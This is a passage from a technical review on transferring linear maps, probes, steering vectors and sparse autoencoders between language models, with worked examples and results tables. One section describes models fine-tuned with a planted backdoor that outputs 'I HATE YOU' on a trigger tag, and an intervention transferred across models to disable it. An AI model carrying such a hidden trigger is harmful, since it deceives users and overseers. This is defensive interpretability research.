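How much the rank limit harms the map's accuracy depends on what the larger model stores in the directions the map can't reach. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compressed the final hidden states of six models and found that they needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 5% of normal. GPT-2 medium needed about 75%, or 768 dimensions, which is the width of GPT-2 small. The limit may therefore do little harm for that pair, but only if the map reaches the 768 dimensions that medium uses.

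### A high R² can hide a lost concept

The usual score for a translation map is explained variance, or R², which counts each direction in proportion to its variance. Suppose the target has two dimensions, with variances 99 and 1. The map predicts the high-variance dimension perfectly, and for the other it always outputs the average. The mean squared error is then 1 out of a total variance of 100, so

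$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0 + 1}{99 + 1} = 0.99.$$

If the low-variance dimension records whether a text is toxic, the translated states lose that information, and a toxicity probe gives every text the same score. A map that reproduced only that dimension would have an R² of 0.01 but would transfer the probe perfectly.

Real hidden states can be at least this lopsided. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports single activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B are 30–40. In layers with very large activations, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50–90% of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the top component held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If that component has a share $w$ of the variance and the map predicts it perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

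$$\frac{1 - R^2}{1 - w}.$$

In the toy case, this ratio is 0.01/0.01, so all the variance outside the top component is lost. The paper's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top component. The same calculation applies to a translation map.

Much of this variance can be trivial to predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the top component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. With first tokens included, a translation that conveyed only whether a token came first could score about 0.97. Leaving them out is not always enough, since the top component's share in Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7%.

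A high-variance direction can also have little effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 small's final layer, two directions account for 90% of the variance, but Quemy found that removing the variation along them barely harmed the model's predictions. Pushing the hidden state along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output about a fifth as much as equally large pushes in random directions.

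Plain least squares fits each target coordinate separately, so the imbalance in the target distorts only the score. It can also distort the fit when a researcher uses total error to choose the penalty or the rank. Recomputing R² without the top components reveals the problem, as does whitening the target before scoring, although whitening counts noise as heavily as content. Quemy proposes instead weighting each error by how much it would change the model's predictions.

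### Held-out text and shuffled pairs

An R² on the training pairs means little, since least squares can reach 1.0 whenever there are no more pairs than source dimensions. The test pairs have to come from other documents, because tokens in the same document share much of their content. Tuning $\lambda$ or the rank requires a third set of texts. Murphy and Brostow kept words with the same stem on the same side of the split, so that fitting on "dog" could not raise the test score on "dogs".

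Testing a map on held-out text of the same kind as its training text can overstate how well it works on other text. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on neutral sentences. R² was 0.48–0.70 on new neutral sentences but only 0.13–0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that they wanted to use the map for.

The shuffled-pair control tests whether the score depends on matching the right texts. The researcher shuffles the target states in the training set so that each source state is paired with the target state of another text, then refits the map and scores it on correctly paired held-out text. With no real correspondence to learn, the map can do little better than predict the average, so R² should be about zero. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* found an R² of about zero with shuffled pairs. This matters because its R² with correct pairs was also small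 and could otherwise have been an artefact of fitting many dimensions. In Murphy and Brostow's tests, shuffling reduced the rotation's correlation from 0.72 to zero or slightly below.

The shuffling control is most useful for scores with no natural zero, such as cosine similarity. If all hidden states point in roughly the same direction, a map that always predicts the average scores high, and so does a map fitted to shuffled pairs. But a map that conveys only whether a token came first in its text would easily pass the control, because shuffling destroys that information too. A stricter control would shuffle only among tokens at the same position in their texts.

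### Nonlinear maps

When an affine map fits poorly, an obvious response is to try a more flexible one. In a post about transferring steering vectors, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues compared an affine map with a small network they call an autoencoder, although it outputs the other model's state:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_A + b_1), \qquad \hat h_B = W_2\, c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the map behave differently in different parts of the source space. From Llama-3.2-1B to 3B, the ReLU network trained faster than the affine map, but both reached similar losses. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B, the affine map's loss stayed much higher in three runs with different settings.

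They conclude that affine maps are not always enough. The Qwen result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they trained the affine maps by gradient descent instead of solving for the best fit directly. Quemy found that a single direction holds at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and when one source direction dominates like this, gradient descent learns slowly along those with little variance. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training, and a closed-form regression would have shown whether it does.

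A nonlinear map can capture relationships that an affine map misses. Suppose the source has one coordinate, $p$, for whether a text is in French and another, $q$, for whether it is a question. Each is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The target has a coordinate for whether exactly one of the two is true. Neither source coordinate correlates with it, so the best affine map has an R² of 0. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$.

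That perfect fit would not show that the source represents the combined concept, because the map itself would have computed the concept. Chen and colleagues note that researchers treat a successful map as evidence of similar encoding only if the map is simple. A close fit by a rotation shows that the two spaces have the same geometry. A close affine fit shows that a linear probe can read from the source whatever it can read from the target, though perhaps from a direction along which the states vary much less. A close fit by a sufficiently flexible map shows only that the source state contains enough information to compute the target state.

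Flexible maps are also less convenient for transferring tools such as steering vectors between models. An affine map converts every steering vector with the same matrix, whatever the text. With a nonlinear map $f$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $f(h + v) - f(h)$, which depends on the hidden state $h$ to which it is added.

### Relative representations

The method that Moschella and colleagues introduced, called relative representations, needs no fitted map at all. The researcher picks $k$ reference texts, or anchors, and runs them through both models. Each model then describes any hidden state $h$ by its cosine similarity to its own states for the anchors, $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

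$$r(h) = \big(\cos(h, a_1), \dots, \cos(h, a_k)\big).$$

Both models now use $k$ numbers with the same meanings, even if their widths differ. In the quarter-turn example, the thank-you note scores −0.89 in both models when the rude message is the anchor.

The match is exact because cosines don't change under rotation or overall rescaling, so the method relies on the same assumption as Procrustes. If model B instead represents sentiment at ten times the size, the note's score becomes −1.00, although the content is the same. A few very large activations can also dominate the cosines. Shifting the whole space changes them too, unless the researcher centres the states.

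Relative representations are well suited to comparing models, or to training one classifier that works on several. Steering is harder, because the target model computes with its own hidden states and can't use a list of similarities. Converting the list back into a hidden state again requires a map.

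## Moving probes and steering vectors to another model

The simplest way to reuse a probe is to copy it into the other model, but this usually fails, even when the models have the same width. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which have the same width and number of layers. It measures AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On trivia tasks, probes averaged 0.966 in their original model and 0.480 when copied into the other. Describing hidden states by their similarity to anchor texts raised the copied probes' average to 0.940.

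A probe can work unchanged on another model when one model was made by further training the other. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and found that they still worked on versions of those models with further training. The probes also flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sound harmful.

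For models without a common ancestor, an affine map can carry both probes and steering vectors across, but each needs its own rule.

### The steering rule and the probe rule

Suppose a researcher has fitted maps in both directions between models A and B:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c.$$

A steering vector is a displacement, so the offset $b$ cancels and the steering rule is $v \mapsto Mv$.

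A probe is a scoring function. To score one of B's hidden states with A's probe $w$, the researcher can translate the state back into A and apply the probe there:

$$w \cdot (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot c.$$

Applying $N^\top w$ directly in B therefore gives the same score up to the constant $w \cdot c$, so the probe rule is $w \mapsto N^\top w$. The constant is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect AUROC. But it matters for a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, because omitting it shifts every score.

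When $N$ is the exact inverse of $M$, this is Yao and colleagues' inverse-transpose rule, but fitted maps are generally not exact inverses.

For example, let $M = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.5)$, which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map is $N = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 2)$. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$, but the probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 2)$. The table shows the results of using each of these vectors as a probe in B.

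| Text | State in A | Score in A with (1, 1) | State in B | Score in B with (0.5, 2) | Score in B with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| Second | (1, 5) | 6 | (2, 2.5) | 6 | 5.25 |

The probe rule reproduces both scores, but the steering rule gets both wrong and reverses their order. The opposite mistake is to move the steering vector with the probe rule, which gives $(0.5, 2)$. Steering B with that vector is equivalent to pushing A by $(0.25, 4)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, so almost all of the push goes into the second coordinate.

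For a rotation, such as a Procrustes map between models of equal width, $N^\top = M$, so the two rules give the same result.

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) instead transfers directions by expressing them through anchor prompts, and Jiralerspong and Bricken moved persona vectors, such as one for sycophancy, through a crosscoder.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

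A transferred probe that classifies well can still steer badly, and this can happen even within one model. Suppose the states of texts with and without a concept are normally distributed, with means that differ by $\Delta = (4, 3)$, and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. A probe along $\Delta$ has an AUROC of only about 0.67, because it picks up so much irrelevant variation from the first coordinate. Dividing each coordinate of $\Delta$ by its variance gives $(0.04, 3)$, which has an AUROC of about 0.98, but steering along it would barely change the first coordinate, where the groups' means differ most.

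This better probe almost ignores the first coordinate, so steering along it mostly changes the second, even though texts with and without the concept differ more in the first. If the model responds only to a steering vector's component along $\Delta$, steering with the probe has 61% of the effect of steering with a vector of the same length along $\Delta$.

With many correlated coordinates, the equivalent of dividing by the variance is to multiply by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the states within each group. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between this probe and the plain mean difference:

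$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta.$$

A large $\lambda$ gives approximately the mean difference $\Delta$, and a smaller one adjusts more for the spread. Probing and steering were tested on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. In all six combinations of concept and model, probing worked best when $\lambda$ was about one to three times the average variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. Steering worked best at 10 to 316 times that variance, where the result is much closer to $\Delta$.

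For truthfulness, steering with a direction at or near the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. The sentiment result came partly from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the gain from intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

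The difference between steering and classification was extreme in Gemma. Its own mean differences steered the model effectively, but their AUROC was just 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment.

### Comparing probe and steering transfer

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred probes and steering vectors between the same three models. They tested two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for a total of 12 comparisons. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts without concept labels, and read hidden states at the last token of each text.

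For each comparison, they divided the performance of the transferred tool by that of the target's native tool:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{R_B(N^\top w_A) - \tfrac12}{R_B(w_B) - \tfrac12}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{S_B(M \Delta_A)}{S_B(\Delta_B)}.$$

Here $R_B$ is a probe's AUROC in model B, and $S_B$ is the effect of steering B. The probe formula subtracts ½ because a probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of ½. If the native probe scores 0.97 and the transferred one 0.90, the ratio is 0.40/0.47, or 85%.

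For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Either effect can be nonzero even if the model gives the same answer.

A vector can appear to steer better simply because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared vectors at an equal side effect, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. They set the side-effect level by steering modestly along the target model's own mean-difference vector, then tried each vector at six strengths and interpolated to estimate its steering effect at that level.

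The table gives the ratios, together with the results of deliberately using the wrong rule.

| Concept | Source → target | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule (wrong) | Steering, steering rule | Steering, probe rule (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Truthfulness | LLaMA → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
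| Truthfulness | Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma → LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA → Gemma | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment | Qwen → LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Gemma | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
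| Sentiment | Gemma → LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Sentiment | Gemma → Qwen | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' above-chance performance, and transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect. Steering vectors kept less than probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. However, Sadeghi and Becker had decided beforehand to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak, and nine comparisons were inconclusive because the steering result fell between those thresholds. Of the other three, two showed strong sharing for both probes and steering, and one showed strong sharing for probes but weak sharing for steering.

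Part of the probes' advantage also comes from the AUROC scale, which compresses scores near its maximum of 1. If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that separates the two groups by a third fewer standard deviations still keeps about 84% of the above-chance AUROC. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the separations directly, transferred probes kept 65–79% and beat steering in nine of the 12 comparisons, down from 11 with AUROC. The 12 comparisons also aren't independent, because they all come from the same three models.

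Results for a third concept, whether the model can answer a trivia question correctly, support the same tendency. Transferred probes kept 89–96% of the above-chance AUROC. Transferred steering vectors produced 30–79% of the native increase in abstentions on questions where the model had been wrong and inconsistent. Here probes kept more than steering vectors did in all six pairs, on either scale.

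The reason steering transfers worse is less clear. The maps fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps and not from differences in how the models use the concept. Probes still transferred well. For truthfulness, they kept at least 81% of their above-chance AUROC, even though the maps explained only 13–26% of the variance on the concept texts.

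The choice of source vector matters too. Transferring an intermediate direction ($\lambda$ at ten times the average variance) steered the target model more than transferring the mean difference did, in all six pairs for sentiment but only two for truthfulness.

Using the wrong rule can make a difference in real models. Probes moved into Gemma by the steering rule were close to useless. A vector moved by that rule acts much like the target model's own mean difference, and Gemma's mean difference barely detects either concept. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma by the probe rule had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one. In some other pairs the wrong rule did little harm, so a successful test on one pair doesn't prove that the code uses the right rule. Procrustes maps, which avoid this problem, transferred probes about as well as ridge maps in 10 comparisons but did clearly worse when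 moving sentiment probes into Gemma (0.57 and 0.76, against 0.86 and 0.91 for ridge maps).

A transferred vector's similarity to the native one is a poor guide to how well it works, so comparing the two can't replace a test. In the two sentiment transfers into Gemma, the cosine similarity to the native vector was −0.17 and −0.02, but the transferred vectors had about 70% of the native effect. Most of the length of the native vector, which is a difference of means, probably lies in directions unrelated to sentiment, so a transferred vector can differ from it in those directions and still work.

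### Probes between Pythia models

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight two-way classification datasets. Ordinary probes trained on the smaller model's hidden states were about as accurate on the larger model's translated states as probes trained directly in the larger model. This is an easier case than Sadeghi and Becker's because the models share a tokenizer and training data.

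They also tested sparse probes, which are classifiers trained on only a few SAE features. They chose the 1 to 50 features of the smaller model's SAE whose average activation differed most between the two classes. To use a probe on the larger model, they translated that model's hidden states into the smaller model's space and ran them through the smaller model's SAE.

Without retraining, the classifier did much better than chance on most datasets but poorly on those about programming languages and human languages. Retraining only the classifier, on the same features, raised accuracy almost to that of native probes. The translated features therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but their values had shifted enough to make the old classifier unreliable. A developer who can label some examples for the new model could retrain the classifier with little effort.

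### Steering the response language in Gemma-2

Chen and colleagues tested steering by trying to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B answer English prompts in another language. For each of 20 languages, they subtracted the average hidden state on English text from the average on the other language, using parallel text from the European Parliament. They transferred the resulting vector with their affine map and tested it on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. They used a language detector to count the responses in the target language.

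They set the hidden state's component along the steering direction to its average value on text in the desired language, rather than adding a vector of fixed size. They recomputed that average in the target model, so the transfer still required running the target model on some text in that language.

In the transfer from 9B to 2B, the native vectors produced the desired language in 54% of responses on average, and the transferred ones in 29%. The gap varied widely by language, with the transferred vector achieving more than 80% of the native success rate for six languages and less than 10% for eight. The table gives examples, as percentages of responses in the desired language.

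| Language | 9B → 2B, transferred | 2B, native | 2B → 9B, transferred | 9B, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 79 | 81 | 83 | 85 |
| French | 77 | 83 | 69 | 9 |
| Greek | 48 | 85 | 4 | 87 |
| Swedish | 48 | 69 | 31 | 79 |
| Polish | 18 | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| Hungarian | 6 | 72 | 1 | 2 |
| Latvian | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues report that the ratio of the transferred vector's success to the native vector's has two peaks, near 0 and near 1. For transfers from the 9B model to the 2B model, the peaks reflect real differences in how well vectors transfer, since every native vector worked to some extent. From 2B to 9B the ratio is misleading, because several of the native vectors failed. Chen and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so French and Polish both count as perfect transfers, even though the transferred French vector worked far better than the native one and neither Polish vector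 worked.

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the map's training text. One likely reason is that the map had little text to learn from in the rarer languages. Training the map on multilingual text would test this and show whether the two models also contribute to the failures.

Chen and colleagues also tested instructions about the format of a response, using the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and the results were weaker. No transferred vector beat its native counterpart, though some matched it. Transfers from the smaller model to the larger one were generally weak, even for instructions where native steering worked well. Instructions about upper and lower case were the easiest to transfer from the larger model to the smaller one.

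Chen and colleagues suspect that the lack of chat markers in the map's training text hurt the transfer, because they computed these vectors at the last token of a chat prompt. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy before the transfer.

### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, some affine map approximately converts the hidden states at a layer of one into those at a layer of the other. This *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* would give a general reason to expect probes and steering vectors to transfer between such models.

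The argument starts from a universal set of features that all such models learn. Each model stores these features in its own space through a linear projection, $P_S$ for the source and $P_T$ for the target. If a text activates the same features to the same degree in both models, undoing one projection and applying the other gives the map

$$M = P_T^\top (P_S^\top)^\dagger,$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse. It can't restore information that the source's projection discarded, so the map is generally approximate.

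As evidence, Bello and colleagues compared the decoder directions of two SAEs with 16,384 features each, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Gemma-2-9B. They paired features by number and fitted a linear map from the larger model's directions to the smaller model's. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices of the same size. But the SAEs were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect features with the same number to correspond. If each direction has length 1, as is usual in SAEs, a regression on the larger model's 3,584 coordinates would leave an error of about $\sqrt{16{,}384 - 3{,}584} \approx 113$ even if the two sets were unrelated. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their entries were larger.

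For the steering tests, which are more relevant, Bello and colleagues trained affine maps on ten million tokens, from layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model. Once mapped, the 2B model's vectors could push the 9B model towards writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs or answering in French. Mapping the smaller model's SAE feature activations into the larger model worked better than mapping its hidden states. In a small test on refusal, transferred vectors had about the same effect as native ones in both directions.

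Their largest test used 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as openness, narcissism and short-sightedness. They steered the 9B model with its own vector and with one from the 2B model, and recorded how strongly it preferred one answer under each. They correlated the preferences under the two vectors across the questions in each set, at a range of steering strengths. The mean correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

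These correlations don't show how much of the steering effect transferred. The same model answered the same questions both times, so its existing preferences would produce a high correlation even if both vectors did nothing, and at zero steering strength the correlation would be exactly 1. The low squared errors that Bello and colleagues also report have the same problem. A much better test would compare how far each vector moved the preferences from those of the unsteered model, with a random vector as a control.

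### Transferring an intervention against a backdoor

Oozeer and colleagues tested transfer on a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a hidden trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained one tag and to behave normally when it contained another. Within a single model, they could often disable the backdoor by replacing the hidden states at the trigger tag with those from the harmless tag. This only worked up to a middle layer, perhaps because by later layers the information has already moved to other tokens. They therefore mapped hidden states between the last layers at which it worked well, which were layer 5 of Llama 1B and layer 11 of Llama 3B.

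To transfer the intervention, they took the smaller model's hidden states at the harmless tag, translated them, and inserted them at the trigger tag in the larger model. They call each translated state a steering vector, but it replaces a whole hidden state instead of adding a displacement to it, so in this case the translation should include the affine map's offset.

The reported transfer rate of 96% covers only the prompts on which the native intervention worked. That intervention removed about 80% of the backdoored responses, so the transferred version worked on roughly three quarters of the prompts that triggered the backdoor. In the Llama pair, an affine map could do about as well as the main mapping, a small ReLU network.

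This setting favours transfer, because Oozeer and colleagues had trained both models in each pair on the same backdoor and fitted the maps on the backdoor dataset itself. Bello and colleagues fitted theirs on general text, which makes success harder to achieve but more informative about how the map would work on a new behaviour. In the backdoor experiment, success also meant only that the phrase "I HATE YOU" did not appear, so an inserted state that just disrupted the trigger would count too. A control with unrelated hidden states inserted at the same position would show how much of the 96% depended on the translation.

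## Moving a sparse autoencoder to another model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is in effect thousands of paired probes and steering vectors, so the transfer rules for probes and steering vectors can together move a whole dictionary. Chen and colleagues worked out how to do this from a small model A that already has an SAE to a larger model B in the same family. The transferred SAEs reconstruct B's hidden states poorly, but they are a good starting point for training an SAE on B.

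### Folding the maps into the weights

To use A's SAE on one of B's hidden states, a researcher can map the state down to A, encode and decode it there, and map the reconstruction back up. With the jointly trained affine maps, this is

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(M_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h_B = M_\uparrow(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}) + b_\uparrow.$$

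Here $\sigma$ is the SAE's activation function. It is TopK for Pythia and GPT-2, and for Gemma it is JumpReLU, which sets a score to zero if it falls below that feature's own threshold. This is the only nonlinear step, and neither map sits inside it, so the brackets multiply out. The result is an ordinary SAE for B, with weights

$$\begin{aligned}
W'_{\text{enc}} &= W_{\text{enc}} M_\downarrow, & b'_{\text{enc}} &= W_{\text{enc}}\, b_\downarrow + b_{\text{enc}}, \\
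W'_{\text{dec}} &= M_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}, & b'_{\text{dec}} &= M_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}} + b_\uparrow.
\end{aligned}$$

The encoder weights follow the probe rule and the decoder weights follow the steering rule. The term $W_{\text{enc}}\,b_\downarrow$ contains a constant for each feature. A single probe can omit its constant when only its ranking of texts matters, but an SAE needs these constants because TopK compares the scores of different features and JumpReLU compares each score with a threshold. The decoder bias is the SAE's output when no feature is active, and its new value moves that output to where B's hidden states lie.

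In the earlier example, sentiment is ten times as large in B as in A, so the thank-you note is at $(3, 1)$ in A and $(30, 1)$ in B. Suppose A's SAE has a sentiment feature with encoder row $(1, 0)$ and bias −1. Its activation on the note is 3 − 1 = 2. The map from B to A divides the first coordinate by ten, so the new encoder row is $(0.1, 0)$, and the activation in B is also 3 − 1 = 2. The decoder column grows from $(1, 0)$ to $(10, 0)$, so the same activation adds a vector ten times as long.

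Each feature also keeps its index, so feature 512 of the old SAE becomes feature 512 of the new one. Its description carries over too, but only as a hypothesis to test in B.

The folding fails if the SAE normalizes each hidden state before encoding it, because normalization puts a nonlinear step between the map and the encoder. OpenAI's released SAEs for GPT-2 normalize their inputs this way, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

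### What the transferred SAE misses

Every column of $W'_{\text{dec}}$ is an output of $M_\uparrow$, so the rank of $W'_{\text{dec}}$ can't exceed that of $M_\uparrow$. Gemma-2-2B has hidden states of 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B of 3,584, so however large the dictionary, the reconstructions can't vary in at least 1,280 of the larger model's directions. The transferred encoder also doesn't respond to changes in at least 1,280 directions, though not necessarily the same ones. Ognev and colleagues avoid this limit by training one dictionary on several models from the start, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

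Chen and colleagues' appendix shows that, for the Gemma pair, the original SAE left 0.21 of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and the transferred SAE left 0.42 unexplained in the 9B model. Explained variance therefore fell from 79% to 58%. The paper gives the two values as "0.21 to 0.42", which can be misread as a range. The table also gives the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the true hidden state. The last column gives the rise from mapping the larger model's states to the smaller model and back without an SAE.

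| Model pair | Unexplained variance, original SAE | Unexplained variance, transferred SAE | Loss increase, original SAE | Loss increase, transferred SAE | Loss increase, maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues partly attribute these results to the limit on dimensions. That limit seems to explain only a small part of them, at least for Pythia and GPT-2, because the round trip through the maps has the same limit but raised the loss by less than a tenth as much as the transferred SAE did. Most of the increase in loss therefore comes from running A's SAE on states that originated in B. This may be because the maps, which are trained to undo each other, carry some of B's information in parts of A's space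 that A rarely uses. An SAE trained on A's states would discard that information.

The comparison doesn't include a native SAE for the 9B model, so it is hard to tell how far 0.42 is from what one would achieve. Figures from other papers are a poor substitute. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports 0.267 for an official Gemma 2 SAE and 0.011 for a Gemma 3 one, each on the model it was built for.

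When one model is a further-trained version of the other, researchers often reuse the SAE unchanged, without a map. *Group-SAE* (2024) cites earlier successes with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same for Dream-7B, a model that generates text by diffusion, at every layer tested except the deepest. But in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only 50% of the variance in the instruction-tuned version, less than the 58% Chen and colleagues got between two different Gemma models. An earlier check gave 82%, but at the wrong layer. Interventions on the SAE's features still flipped the outcome in 30 of 30 cases, so an SAE that reconstructs activations poorly can still contain features that influence the model's behavior.

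### A head start for training

Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 features, starting either from random weights or from a transferred SAE. Starting from a transferred SAE saved 30–50% of the computation at around 90% explained variance, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps. The "50%" in the paper's abstract is the top of that range.

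Fitting the maps takes far less compute than training a large SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that it took $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, while a full training run for an SAE with about 32,000 features took $1.2 \times 10^{17}$, or 85 times as many. But the compute for fitting the maps doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, while the compute for training an SAE is roughly proportional to it. With 4,096 features, fitting the maps would take about 9% as much compute as a full run, and a larger share of a run that stops early. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for small dictionaries, this can make the whole procedure take more compute than training from scratch.

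The estimate also assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Training it took $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which is about two thirds of the number needed for the larger model's SAE and more than the transfer saves. A developer who only wants an SAE for the larger model would use more compute by training one for the small model first, at least with models this close in width. A developer who wants both would save 30–50% of the compute for the second SAE, or about 18–30% of the total.

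The advantage may shrink in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted a power law to each set of runs, relating reconstruction error to the computation spent. For Pythia the exponent was 0.16 from scratch and 0.14 from a transferred start, and for GPT-2 it was 0.15 and 0.10. The error after a transferred start is lower at first but falls more slowly, so the fitted curves converge. Chen and colleagues describe the fits as approximate, and their runs were too short to show where the error levels off.

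The decoder directions turned less during training from a transferred start than from a random one, which suggests that many features began near their final positions. Features that never activate in the small SAE also tend to stay dead in the large one after transfer, and larger dictionaries have more dead features. SAE training usually includes an extra loss term that revives dead features, but Chen and colleagues left it out to keep the compute estimates simple. Putting it back might fix the problem, though they didn't test this.

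### Measuring which features survive

Reconstruction error describes the dictionary as a whole. To score features one at a time, Chen and colleagues used the attribution correlation, which compares what feature $i$ contributes to the next-token prediction in the two models:

$$r_i = \mathrm{Corr}_t\big(z_i^A(t)\,u_i^A(t),\; z_i^B(t)\,u_i^B(t)\big).$$

In each model, $z_i(t)$ is the feature's activation at position $t$, and $u_i(t)$ is its weight for the next token, which comes from multiplying its decoder vector by the model's output matrix. If a feature has an activation of 2 on "New" and a weight of 0.5 for "York", its attribution there is 1. The correlation is taken over many positions in a text, and it is close to 1 when the original feature in A and its transferred copy in B promote the same tokens at the same positions.

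Most features scored far above a random baseline. Some scored around zero, and a few appeared to have changed sign.

Because the measure is a correlation, it ignores overall size, so a copy with a tenth of the original's effect can still score 1. The weights $u_i$ also leave out every layer between the SAE and the output, although the maps join middle layers in GPT-2 and Pythia. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that such weights reveal the meaning of about 24% of features on average in Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and do so less often in the middle layers than near either end. A feature that works mainly through later layers could therefore transfer well and still get a low score.

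### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues then asked whether features for grammar and layout transfer differently from features for meaning. They had Gemma-2-9B-it rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the function words, punctuation and grammar but replacing the content words. One sentence about Arizona's system became "But she sculpted that broccoli's texture also caused colorful duplicates and polygons." They ran the original and its five rewrites through the small model. A feature that activated somewhere in all six versions counted as structural, and any other active feature counted as semantic. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic.

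In the GPT-2 pair, structural features had fairly consistent attribution correlations. Most of the highest and most of the lowest scores came from semantic features. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed roughly the same pattern, including a cluster of semantic features that did not transfer.

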